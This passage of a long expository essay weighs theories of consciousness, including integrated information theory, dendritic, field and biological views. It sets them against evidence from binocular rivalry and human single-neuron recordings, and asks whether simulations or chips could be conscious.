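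The comparison is imperfect, because astronomers eventually found evidence of black holes, whereas no observation could reveal that a talking copy has no experience. The reply also won't persuade someone who doubts IIT, since the copy will say that it has also checked its reports against its experience. But the unfolding argument would rule out more theories than most of IIT's critics want. The copy has a different causal organisation from the brain and need not reproduce its spikes, so the argument applies equally to Chalmers's functionalism and the identity claim. If it succeeds, it leaves only theories on which behaviour settles whether a system is conscious. It is more reasonable to conclude that reports can't decide between theories that agree about human brains but disagree about unusual copies of them.

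### Simulating a brain on a computer

A feed-forward human brain would be impossibly large, but a conventional computer poses a similar problem in practice, because its software could represent every neuron, every synapse and all the feedback between them. Tononi and Koch argue that a simulated brain has only simulated causal power. In their view, simulating a brain doesn't make a computer conscious, just as simulating a giant star doesn't make a computer bend the space around it.

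The analogy assumes that consciousness resembles mass. A functionalist will say it is more like arithmetic, because a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Tononi and Koch's stronger argument is about the hardware. The computer is a physical object with causes and effects, so IIT applies to its transistors. Each transistor exchanges signals with only a few others, far fewer than a cortical neuron does. Tononi and Koch therefore suspected that the machine would break up into many tiny complexes, each with very little Φ and lasting about as long as a tick of the computer's clock. They didn't calculate this for any computer.

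Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a computer small enough to analyse. They built the computer and the system it simulates from simple on/off units. Like ordinary computers, it stores its program in memory, so changing the program changes what it simulates without changing the circuits. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the simulated network, PQRS, has four units, the computer has 117, and the computer's Φ is below 6 ibits, the theory's unit of integrated information. The computer reproduces the network's function exactly, but not its cause–effect structure. Findlay and colleagues show that this holds whatever function the simulated system performs. They conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without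 having our experiences.

This is also why IIT and Chalmers disagree about the person who keeps track of every neuron on paper. Chalmers looks at whether the records change as the neurons would, while a supporter of IIT looks at the physical parts that change them, which here are a person and a pencil. Tononi and Koch make the same point about the simplest kind of computer, a Turing machine, whose moving head reads and writes symbols on a long tape. They argue that the causal power is in the head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time, however rich the system described on the tape.

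The result for any computer depends on which of its parts count as the units. Under IIT, the units are whichever grouping of parts, over whatever length of time, gives the most Φ. A block of transistors could therefore count as a single unit if that gave a higher value. But it isn't feasible to check every grouping in a processor with billions of transistors, so the conclusion about real computers is an extrapolation from a machine with 117 units.

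The theory's treatment of simple devices makes this conclusion harder to accept. According to Tononi and Koch, a light detector connected to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience, enough to distinguish "this" from "not this". A supercomputer that simulated every neuron in a human brain might contain nothing more than a great many such traces. They admit that this strongly violates our intuitions, but those intuitions are based mostly on animals, in which intelligence and consciousness occur together.

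### Chips wired like brains

This argument concerns the causal structure of computers, not the silicon they are made of. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would break up into unconnected parts whatever software it ran, but that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its causal structure closely resembled ours. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) likewise attributes the problem to the internal organisation of computers, which is highly modular and typically feed-forward. In a note to their paper, Tononi and Koch write that they see no reason why neuromorphic hardware couldn't one day approximate our level of consciousness, as long as the model of the brain is built into the circuits rather than run as software on a digital computer.

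Exchanging spikes isn't enough for a chip to meet that condition. If each silicon neuron is a separate circuit that directly affects thousands of others and is affected by them, the chip might form a large complex. But if one circuit updates a thousand simulated neurons in turn, reading their voltages from memory, IIT's supporters will analyse that circuit and its memory, much as they would a conventional processor. Both chips could emit the same list of spikes. Someone who accepts the broad reading of the identity claim would then have to treat them alike, while a supporter of IIT would need their wiring diagrams to compare them. For the same reason, under IIT, a replay doesn't recreate an experience if the neurons no longer affect one another.

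*From cacophony to hierarchy* arranges descriptions of a system on five levels: its behaviour, its computations, its intrinsic causal structure, its organisation as a living organism, and its relation to its environment. IIT belongs on the third level. A neuromorphic chip and a conventional computer running the same network could match on the first two levels but differ on the third, so people's verdicts on the chip would depend on which level they thought was critical. In the paper's illustrative model, evidence about fine-grained organisation carries more weight than surface evidence, so a chip's circuits are more informative than its conversation. The paper treats claims that consciousness needs a particular material separately from the levels, as limits on what a system with the right organisation can be made of.

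## The view that living tissue does work that spikes leave out

Integrated information theory holds that silent neurons can contribute to consciousness, but its worked examples treat each unit as either on or off. A living neuron does much more than switch on and off. If it fires five times a second and each spike lasts 2 milliseconds, it spends only 1 percent of its time spiking. During the other 99 percent, its voltage drifts up and down, calcium enters its dendrites, its currents contribute to the electric field around it, and it uses energy to stay alive.

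Neuroscientists know so much about spikes partly because spikes are the easiest signal to record from a single cell. A fine wire beside a neuron can detect each one. Following the voltage in a thin dendrite requires a glass pipette sealed onto the membrane, or a molecule whose glow changes with the voltage. Slower electrical signals are also easy to record, even through the skull, but they mix the activity of many thousands of cells. Critics therefore suspect that people identify consciousness with spikes because spikes are easy to record from single cells.

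Someone who holds that consciousness is a pattern of spikes can accept that all these other processes affect when neurons fire. The processes count against that view only if one of them can change an experience while the spikes stay the same.

### Dendrites that combine two inputs

The cortex has six layers. The large pyramidal cells of layer 5 have short basal dendrites around the cell body and one long apical dendrite that extends to layer 1, just under the brain's surface. Sensory signals arrive mainly near the cell body. Layer 1 receives mostly feedback, from cortical areas that handle later stages of processing and from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. An input at the far end of the apical dendrite fades almost completely before it reaches the cell body.

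The two sites can still work together. When the cell body fires, the spike also travels backwards up the apical dendrite. If feedback arrives there at about the same time, calcium channels open and produce a pulse lasting tens of milliseconds, which makes the cell body fire a rapid burst. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm (2018), in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, describe this as a way of amplifying relevant signals, and argue that both the level and the contents of consciousness depend on it. A simple sketch of the amplification is

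$$r = b\,(1 + c\,a)$$

where *b* is the firing rate that the input near the cell body would produce alone, *a* is the strength of the feedback, *c* is how well the two sites are coupled, and *r* is the resulting rate.

In 2020, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum tested what anaesthetics do to this coupling in mice. As ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* explains, they used light to excite the far ends of the apical dendrites. In awake mice the cell bodies fired strongly, and three different anaesthetics blocked this response. Blocking certain glutamate and acetylcholine receptors had the same effect, as did switching off part of the thalamus. In terms of the sketch, *c* had fallen to nearly zero. With Jaan Aru, Suzuki and Larkum then proposed dendritic integration theory, in which consciousness requires this coupling and the thalamus helps control it. The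 theory explains how an anaesthetic can abolish experience while sensory signals still reach the cortex.

Suzuki and Larkum detected the coupling by its effect on spikes, so the anaesthetics had also changed the firing. *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that, under several anaesthetics, layer 5 pyramidal cells in mice became active in step across large distances, while other types of cortical cell did not. The synchrony changed as the mice lost and regained consciousness, so a spike theorist can attribute the loss to the abnormal firing pattern. Anaesthetics also act outside the cortex. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reviews work on rats in which high concentrations of isoflurane reduced the thalamus's sustained response to whisker movements to a brief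 one. Uncoupled dendrites are therefore one of several possible reasons why a mouse loses consciousness under anaesthesia.

It is also unclear how far the two-site picture applies to other cells. Wong Campos and colleagues (2026) imaged voltages in pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3 in mice and found that the voltage rose and fell largely together throughout the dendrites, with only weak signs of separate compartments. This makes the theory harder to extend to the rest of the cortex, but doesn't refute it, because these cells are smaller than those in layer 5.

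If coupling matters in its own right, two cells that fire at the same rate can contribute differently to experience. In the sketch, a cell with *b* = 30 and no feedback fires 30 times a second. So does a cell with *b* = 10, *a* = 1 and *c* = 2, but only the second cell has combined two inputs. On a strict reading of the theory, only the second contributes to experience. On a milder reading, coupling matters because it causes bursts, which are already part of the spike pattern. Experimenters could look for trials in which layer 5 cells fire alike but their dendrites behave differently, and see whether the animal's later choices differ. If they did, the firing of those cells would not fully explain those choices, though the dendrites might still have acted through spikes in other cells.

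### Electric fields between cells

Currents that cross a neuron's membrane also flow through the fluid outside it. If we treat brain tissue as a uniform conductor, the voltage they produce at a point **r** is

$$\phi(\mathbf{r},t) = \frac{1}{4\pi\sigma}\sum_k \frac{I_k(t)}{|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}_k|}$$

where σ is the conductivity of the tissue and $I_k$ is the current entering the fluid at position $\mathbf{r}_k$. Doubling the distance to a source halves its contribution. A list of spikes includes neither the positions of the cells nor the sizes of the currents, so two brains with the same spikes could have different fields.

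These fields are weak. *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays* puts voltages in the fluid of the cortex at about 0.1 millivolts, a tiny fraction of the voltage change that a resting neuron needs to fire. Many researchers have therefore ignored ephaptic coupling, the effect of these fields on neighbouring cells.

In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) measured the effect of electric fields on neurons in slices of rat cortex, using 12 pipettes placed inside and outside the cells. They found that the fields could strongly influence the timing of spikes, even though the voltage at the cell body changed by less than 0.5 millivolts. According to *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*, this was especially true of fields that fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

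A small voltage change can matter to a neuron already close to threshold. If its voltage is climbing by 1 millivolt per millisecond, an extra 0.5 millivolts makes it spike half a millisecond earlier, which is over three times the timing error Muniz allows for a copied spike. A copy of the brain may therefore have to include the fields just to get the spike times right. Jæger and Tveito (2026) point out in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* that most models calculate the neuron and the field separately and so leave out how each affects the other. Their own model solves for both together.

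The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden makes the much bolder claim that the brain's electromagnetic field is itself conscious. Spikes are separate events in separate cells, but the field at any point combines contributions from many cells at once, and McFadden thinks this explains why experience is unified. On his theory, conscious states affect behaviour because the field influences which neurons fire.

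The experiments on slices support the last step by showing that fields can shift spikes, but they are not evidence that the field is conscious. The appeal to unity is also doubtful, because a field has no edges. The fields of two people sitting together overlap weakly with each other and with those of nearby power cables, so the theory needs a rule for where one mind stops. Another difficulty is that people in MRI scanners generally go on thinking as usual, in magnetic fields vastly stronger than the brain's own. McFadden's supporters can fairly reply that a steady magnetic field hardly affects the voltages across membranes, but this shifts attention from the field as a whole to the part that acts on neurons.

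To test McFadden's theory against the spike theory, an experimenter would have to cancel the brain's electromagnetic field with electrodes while supplying each neuron with just enough current to keep its firing unchanged. The subject's experience would change or disappear if McFadden is right, and stay the same if consciousness is a pattern of spikes.

### Slow rhythms and inexact copies

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, suspects that experience depends on both spikes and slower, more widespread electrical rhythms. In these rhythms, ions move back and forth across membranes, often without triggering a spike. The rhythms differ between sleep, waking and anaesthesia, but many neuroscientists think they are byproducts, which Godfrey-Smith likens to the hum of an old computer. Synchrony alone does not show that the rhythms have a function,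 since pendulum clocks also synchronise without this helping them to tell the time.

Godfrey-Smith's favourite evidence comes from flies. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023) describes an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and others in which each fly saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. The flicker shows up in the fly's brain activity, so the researchers could tell which object it was attending to. Flies normally prefer the larger one. After the researchers paired the smaller object with light that activated a reward circuit, the flies attended to that object more, and their own faster brain rhythm locked on to its flicker.

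This shows that the rhythm follows attention, but not that attention depends on it. Godfrey-Smith concedes that changing the rhythm directly would be more convincing, and mentions work in which people did better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp brought a slow rhythm into closer synchrony. But such a device can also change when neurons fire, and better memory isn't a change in how anything feels. His other argument is openly speculative. Experience at any moment includes mood, bodily feeling and background sounds as well as whatever has our attention, and he thinks large-scale rhythms, which many influences modify at once, have the right form to explain this.

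Godfrey-Smith has a stronger argument against replacing neurons one at a time. Chalmers assumes that each chip does exactly what the old neuron did, but Godfrey-Smith doubts that this has a definite meaning, since it leaves open how exact the timing must be. A chip that takes a millisecond longer than the neuron over some process is a slightly different copy. Such differences could add up as surgeons replace more neurons, and then there is no reason to assume that experience stays the same.

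Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy and could have fired a little earlier or later anyway, so a chip is good enough if it stays within that range. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through use, so small differences compound over time. That is true, but a person's brain also changes slightly from day to day without any sign that experience fades. To show that a silicon brain would feel nothing, Godfrey-Smith would need to say which differences matter. He accepts that his argument leaves this open and only removes a reason for thinking that the material can't matter.

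### Cells that keep themselves alive

John Searle used the term "biological naturalism" for the view that conscious states are higher-level features of brain processes and can't be reduced to them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses it differently in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he proposes that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

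Seth thinks the brain predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to correct its best guess about what is causing them, and that this guess is what we perceive. The brain also predicts the state of the body, such as its temperature, and these predictions serve as targets because the body can act to make them come true. On his view, emotions and moods are perceptions that come with this regulation. Regulation continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own components and outer boundary, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production.

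Seth connects perception with self-production through the free energy principle. If *s* is a sensory signal and *p*(*s*) is its probability according to the organism's own model, the free energy *F* is

$$F = -\ln p(s) + D, \qquad D \ge 0$$

where *D* measures how far the organism's guess about the signal's causes falls short of the best guess its model allows. The first term is the surprise. It is 0.69 for a signal with a probability of one half, and 4.61 for one with a probability of one in a hundred. An organism can't measure surprise directly, but since *F* is never smaller, keeping *F* low keeps surprise low too, and the organism stays in the conditions it needs to survive. Seth suggests that metabolism and perception may both minimise free energy in the same physical sense, though he notes that researchers dispute this.

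He also gives examples of how closely a neuron's signalling depends on its upkeep. Work by Chintaluri and Vogels suggests that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. The philosopher Rosa Cao points to nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would need to detect it, or some substitute, at an enormous number of places. These examples give reason to expect that the spikes would be hard to copy, but they do not show that metabolism contributes to experience other than through the spikes.

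Even some of Seth's allies question his use of prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) objects that much of what animals do has little to do with avoiding surprise. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in a den where little surprises him, but he has to leave it to find a mate. Some corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never receive any sign of whether the timing was right. If action often doesn't serve prediction, prediction alone can't support the argument from life to experience. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner raises the separate concern that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

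Neurons go on rebuilding themselves while a patient is under anaesthesia, so self-maintenance can't explain the difference between being awake and being unconscious. Seth can accept this, because he claims only that life is necessary for consciousness and leaves open what distinguishes conscious living things from the rest. To test whether self-maintenance is necessary apart from its effect on spikes, someone would need to keep neurons firing normally while a machine took over all their upkeep.

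### Meat machines and mixed scales

Ned Block's 2025 paper on whether only "meat machines" can be conscious distinguishes a role from the mechanism that fills it. For example, a window and a biscuit are both fragile, meaning that they break when struck, but different internal structures make them so. Functionalists assume that having the right role is enough for consciousness. Block argues, without relying on free energy, that the biological mechanism filling the role may matter as well.

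Block has suggested that one mechanism behind experience may be the constant alternation between electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them. Godfrey-Smith offers another explanation of why nervous systems use both. Chemicals broadcast through the body are slow, and direct electrical connections are fast but hard to modify through learning. A system that needs both speed and learning might therefore combine the two, whether or not this has anything to do with experience.

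Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that brains compute but reject the idea that the material is irrelevant. In Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), they present their "biological computationalism" as a third path between functionalism and biological naturalism. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, its two main claims are that brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes in a fluid medium, and that they compute at several inseparable scales, which saves energy.

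An ordinary computer does have separate scales, so a programmer can ignore the exact voltage on each transistor. Nobody designed the brain in this way. Whether spikes form a self-contained level in it is a question that researchers can in principle answer by measurement. Let *S* be the spikes and *X* everything else in the brain. Spikes are self-contained if

$$I(S_{t+1};\, X_t \mid S_t) = 0$$

This means that once we know the present spikes, knowing the rest of the brain's state doesn't help us predict the next ones. The condition must fail over short intervals, because subthreshold voltages help determine which neurons fire next. A longer record of past spikes would supply some of the missing information, but it might not account for the effects of fields and diffusing chemicals.

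Such a result would support Milinkovic and Aru's description of the brain, but it wouldn't show that the other processes are part of experience. Blood flow would pass the same test, because neurons soon fire differently without the oxygen it carries, yet few people think that oxygen is part of the experience of a toothache.

### What could show more than an effect on spikes

Spike theorists reply to all these proposals that nobody has shown a person's report changing without a change in firing. That is correct, but it doesn't favour spikes, because a report can't change unless motor neurons fire differently. The same problem undermined Muniz's proposed test. The dependence of reports on firing also creates a difficulty for the critics, because a patient who kept every spike would report no change even if surgeons had cancelled the brain's field or taken over its metabolism.

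More indirect evidence could come from comparing dendritic voltages or slow rhythms with experiences, as Churchland compared firing rates with colours. If shades that look nearly alike to a person consistently produced very different firing in the visual cortex but nearly the same dendritic voltages, that would be a reason to identify the experience with the voltages. A spike theorist could still appeal to firing elsewhere in the brain, but would have to find a pattern that fits the experience as well as the voltages do. None of the studies described in this section makes such a comparison.

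### A richer copy or a living one

These views differ a great deal in what they ask of an artificial system.

| View | What the hardware would need | Must it be alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Dendritic integration theory | Units that combine two streams of input, with a control that can uncouple them | No |
| McFadden's field theory | A field that spans the system and acts back on its parts | No |
| Godfrey-Smith | Physical rhythms that interact with spikes, and something like cell membranes | Perhaps not fully |
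| Biological computationalism | Continuous and discrete processes, at scales that can't be separated | Not by definition |
| Block's suggestion | Possibly a mixture of electrical and chemical signalling | Not settled |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Parts that continually produce and maintain themselves | Yes, though not necessarily carbon-based |

A program can combine inputs as the first row describes, and engineers can also build that combination into a circuit. The next three rows require physical processes that a program can only represent, though they may be possible in silicon. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Engineers normally work hard to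 prevent such effects so that the same program will run on any machine, and preventing them uses extra energy. A chip that exploited such effects would be closer to what McFadden, Godfrey-Smith, and Milinkovic and Aru have in mind, but it wouldn't be alive.

Critics complain that biological views don't say what living tissue contributes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that it isn't always clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it should matter. The complaint is unfair to dendritic integration theory, which specifies a cell, a mechanism and an experiment, though its mechanism is also the easiest to copy. The complaint is a more serious problem for Seth's view. He describes in detail what living cells do, but the step from keeping oneself alive to feeling anything is the least explained part of his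 argument. Functionalists can't explain why the right organisation should feel like anything either.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau asks why consciousness should need special biology when motor control doesn't, a question SelfAwarePatterns (2025) discusses in *Biological computation and the nature of software*. The brain's control of an arm also involves dendrites, fields and metabolism, yet a robot without any of them can pick up a cup.

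Seth would answer that movement is a matter of what a system does, whereas consciousness is not, or not primarily. That explains why the robot is no counterexample. But it also weakens the argument from nitric oxide and protective spikes, which shows only that a chip would have trouble doing what a neuron does. If consciousness isn't a matter of what a system does, a chip's success or failure at copying a neuron's behaviour is no evidence of whether it has experience.

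## What recording and stimulating neurons has shown

People can't report a change in experience unless some of their neurons fire differently, so researchers were bound to find firing that correlates with such reports. The more useful findings are about which neurons change their firing and which don't, how early the change occurs, and what a person or animal does when an experimenter makes a few neurons fire.

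### A different picture for each eye

In ordinary viewing, the light reaching the eyes and the experience usually change together, so an increase in a neuron's firing could be related to either. In binocular rivalry, the experience changes while the light stays the same. If one eye gets a picture of a face and the other a sunburst, people see the face for a few seconds, then the sunburst, then the face again.

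Monkeys seem to go through the same alternation. In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, Leopold and Logothetis (1996) trained two monkeys to press levers to report which of two sets of stripes they saw. To check that the monkeys weren't guessing, the researchers sometimes faded one set into the orientation of the other, so that both eyes saw the same thing. The monkeys got more than 95 percent of these trials right. Their alternations also varied in length much as people's do.

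Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997), in *The role of temporal cortical areas in perceptual organization*, recorded further along the visual pathway, in the inferior temporal cortex, where many cells respond to whole objects such as faces. The monkeys pulled one lever for a sunburst and another for people, animals and other objects, and let go when they saw a mixture. Logothetis (1998), in *Single units and conscious vision*, reports that about 90 percent of cells there fired according to what the monkey saw. According to *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning*, researchers have not detected any such cells at the other end of the pathway, in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes.

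| Area, from the eye onwards | Cells whose firing changed with the monkey's report |
|---|---|
| Lateral geniculate nucleus | none detected |
| V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex | 18% (6 of 33) |
| V4 | 38% (26 of 68) |
| MT, which responds to motion | 43% |
| Inferior temporal cortex | about 90% |

Some cells in the middle rows changed in the opposite direction. Of the 26 in V4, 12 fired most when the monkey saw the stripes that normally drove them, and 6 fired most when those stripes were invisible. The other 8 had shown no preferred orientation in ordinary viewing.

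Most cells in the early areas went on firing for stripes that the monkey didn't see. Leopold and Logothetis called it puzzling that so much firing was not enough for seeing. Logothetis adds that many cells in the visual cortex respond to their usual stimulus even in an anaesthetised animal. A neuron in V1 can therefore signal stripes that the animal doesn't experience. If an experience is a pattern of spikes, the pattern has to include spikes from other cells too.

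*Enhanced perceptual selection* also cites studies in which fMRI signals from the lateral geniculate nucleus did change with perception during rivalry. Since fMRI probably follows the input to cells more closely than their output, synaptic activity may track the experience there even though spikes don't, which is the kind of case critics of the spike theory need. But the scans came from people and the single-cell recordings from monkeys, and the changing input could come from neurons in the cortex whose spikes do follow the experience.

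### Leaving out the report

When a monkey pulls a lever to report what it sees, some of the recorded firing might come from making the decision and preparing the movement. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, avoided the lever by adding a small dot to each eye's picture. The two dots jumped about and were in different places. A monkey generally sees only the dot in the picture it is seeing at that moment, and looks at it, so its gaze indicates which picture it sees. When six people did the same task while also pressing buttons to report what they saw, their eye movements agreed with their reports 93 percent of the time on average.

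Hesse and Tsao recorded from two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. The recordings came from two patches of inferior temporal cortex that specialise in faces. In the middle patch, 57 percent of the face-selective cells followed what the monkey saw, and in the patch furthest forward 73 percent did. Both figures are lower than the 90 percent found earlier, but the choice of cells and the statistical tests also differed, so the gap doesn't show that reporting had inflated the earlier result.

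From the firing of many cells at once, a computer could tell on a single trial whether the monkey saw the face or the object. It was right 78 percent of the time on average, against 95 percent when the pictures really alternated. More surprisingly, the same cells also revealed the picture that the monkey didn't see. The computer used a weighted sum,

$$y = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the firing rate of cell *i* and $w_i$ is the weight it receives. One set of weights recovers the visible picture and another the hidden one.

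An invented example with two cells shows how this is possible. Let *s* be 1 if the visible picture contains a round shape and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h* be the same for the hidden picture. Suppose the cells fire at

$$r_1 = 10 + 4s + 2h, \qquad r_2 = 10 + 2s + 4h$$

Then $2r_1 - r_2 = 10 + 6s$, which depends only on what the monkey sees, and $2r_2 - r_1 = 10 + 6h$, which depends only on what it doesn't see. The spikes carry both pieces of information equally, and neither cell is a "consciousness neuron".

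This result is awkward for anyone who expects the spikes in one area to determine what an animal experiences. They can say that the experience is a particular combination of firing rates, but then they have to explain what is special about that combination. An obvious answer is that other neurons respond to it, but that explanation involves the rest of the network. The result also relies indirectly on human reports, because the evidence that eye movements reveal what a monkey sees comes from people who pressed buttons to report what they saw.

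The method matters even more for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where much of the activity that fMRI had linked to rivalry disappeared when people no longer had to report what they saw. Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, recorded from populations of neurons there while monkeys saw opposite motions in the two eyes. The monkeys didn't have to report anything, because their eyes reflexively followed the dominant motion. The neurons' firing still showed which motion they saw. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* cites this kind of result and reports recordings from people, in which prefrontal signals began to distinguish seen from unseen stimuli after about 200 to 300 milliseconds.

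Hesse and Tsao object that the eye reflex persists in monkeys under low doses of the anaesthetic ketamine, which diminishes awareness. The reflex is therefore an imperfect guide to what the animal sees. Still, the prefrontal results make it hard to argue that prefrontal firing reflects only the act of reporting.

### Patients who can say what they saw

Doctors sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start. With the patients' consent, researchers can use fine wires on the same electrodes to record from single neurons. The doctors decide where to place the electrodes, and often choose the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus.

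Quian Quiroga, Mukamel and colleagues (2008), in *Human single-neuron responses at the threshold of conscious recognition*, showed five patients familiar faces, animals and buildings for 33 to 264 milliseconds. A second image followed immediately, making the first harder to see. Patients recognised 47 percent of the pictures at the shortest duration and 96 percent at the longest. Of 440 recorded units (each a single neuron or a few whose signals couldn't be separated), 68 responded to at least one picture.

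One neuron fired in response to a picture of the World Trade Center. When the picture appeared for 66 milliseconds, the patient recognised it on three trials, and the neuron fired five to eight spikes each time. It didn't fire on the five trials when the patient failed to recognise the picture. Neurons typically began responding about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared, long after a brief picture had disappeared.

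Most responses were less clear-cut. To measure how well spikes predicted recognition, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used a quantity equivalent to

$$A = P(n_{\text{rec}} > n_{\text{unrec}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(n_{\text{rec}} = n_{\text{unrec}})$$

where the two *n*'s are the spike counts on a randomly chosen recognised trial and a randomly chosen unrecognised one. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The median over 55 responses was 0.71, so a single neuron's firing usually gave a useful hint and not a verdict.

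Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017), in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, report that neurons there also responded to pictures that patients didn't notice. These responses came later and were weaker than responses to noticed pictures, and their spikes were more spread out in time. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, this led the researchers to argue that awareness goes with a precise pattern of spiking, not simply with whether a neuron is active. That fits a theory about spike patterns better than one about which cells are active.

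But these neurons probably don't produce the visual experience. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* suggests that they represent a concept the person is aware of, so that the person can later remember having seen it. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can still see but can no longer form lasting memories of what happens to them. Recordings from the human visual cortex would be more informative, but most single-neuron recordings in people come from places that depth electrodes reach, as *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* notes.

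### Firing that comes too early

If an experience is a pattern of spikes, the two have to happen at the same time. Gelbard-Sagiv, Mudrik and colleagues (2018), in *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception*, compared when neurons fired with when nine patients reported what they saw during binocular rivalry. Patients let go of a button as soon as a hidden picture began to emerge. They then watched a film, the same in both eyes, that imitated the alternations they had reported by gradually fading one picture into the other.

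The table shows how long before the report the combined firing of the active cells departed from its usual level.

| Recorded region | During rivalry | During the film |
|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal cortex | 1,885 ms | 131 ms |
| Medial temporal lobe | 1,072 ms | 455 ms |

Some of this lead is the time people need to notice a change and move a finger. In one session, the patient's reports lagged about 0.7 seconds behind the changes in the film. Reaction time doesn't obviously explain why the firing started so much earlier during rivalry, and Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues suggest that this early firing helped bring about the new experience.

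If so, the early firing is a cause of the experience and can't be the experience itself. The frontal firing was also a poor candidate for the experience because it was the same whichever picture was about to appear. Someone who thinks consciousness is a pattern of spikes would have to identify the experience with the later spikes that occur while the person is seeing the picture.

Nobody knows exactly when an experience starts. Rivalry often changes in patches, and patients may have taken longer to report such a change than a smooth fade. Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues doubt this, because some temporal-lobe neurons had the same timing in both conditions. The frontal recordings also came from very few people, three for one area and two for the other. Even with more patients, researchers would still be estimating when an experience starts from a report that comes after it.

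### The 40-hertz proposal

In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed a testable hypothesis that we become aware of an object when the neurons representing its features fire in step, at around 40 hertz, or one cycle every 25 milliseconds.

The brain has to keep track of which features belong together. When someone sees a red square and a green circle, cells for red, green, squares and circles are all active, so something has to mark the redness as belonging to the square. Shadlen and Movshon (1999) describe how Reinhard Eckhorn's group and Wolf Singer's developed Christoph von der Malsburg's idea that timing could do this. The cells for "red" and "square" might fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and those for "green" and "circle" at 10, 35 and 60. All four kinds of cell fire equally often. If the "green" cells fired in time with the "square" cells instead, their rates would stay the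 same, but the brain would now represent a green square.

Researchers can measure how closely two rhythms keep in step by comparing their phases, meaning how far each has got through its cycle:

$$R = \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i(\theta_n - \varphi_n)} \right|$$

Here θ and φ are the phases of the two rhythms at the *n*-th measurement. *R* is 1 if one rhythm always lags the other by the same amount, and close to 0 if the lag varies at random over many measurements.

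The proposal made 40-hertz firing famous, but the evidence soon proved hard to reconcile with it. Many of the cat recordings that had inspired it were made under anaesthesia. In 2005, Imas and colleagues found that anaesthetic gases strengthened the gamma activity (fast rhythms of roughly 30 to 80 hertz) that flashes of light evoked in the visual cortex of rats. Gamma activity also occurs in dreamless sleep and during some seizures.

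Experiences can also occur without much gamma rhythm. Hermes and colleagues reported in 2015 that striped patterns produced a strong gamma rhythm in people's visual cortex. Many other images produced little or none, even though people could see them. By 2003, Crick and Koch themselves no longer thought that synchronised firing at around 40 hertz was sufficient for awareness.

The evidence doesn't rule out every theory based on synchrony. A strong gamma rhythm at one electrode doesn't show that distant regions are synchronised, and anaesthetics can disrupt long-range coordination while leaving local gamma intact. Someone could still propose that an experience is synchrony among particular neurons in several regions. That would be consistent with the evidence from anaesthesia, but it would mean that the rhythm matters only in the right cells with the right connections.

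### What two theories predicted

The Cogitate consortium tested two recent predictions about timing and synchrony. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a sudden burst of activity involving the prefrontal cortex, called "ignition", makes it widely available in the brain. Its supporters predicted one burst when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, since both events change what the person experiences. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) predicted that regions at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible.

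Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the consortium's results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Varying the duration let the researchers tell whether brain activity came in a brief burst or lasted as long as the image.

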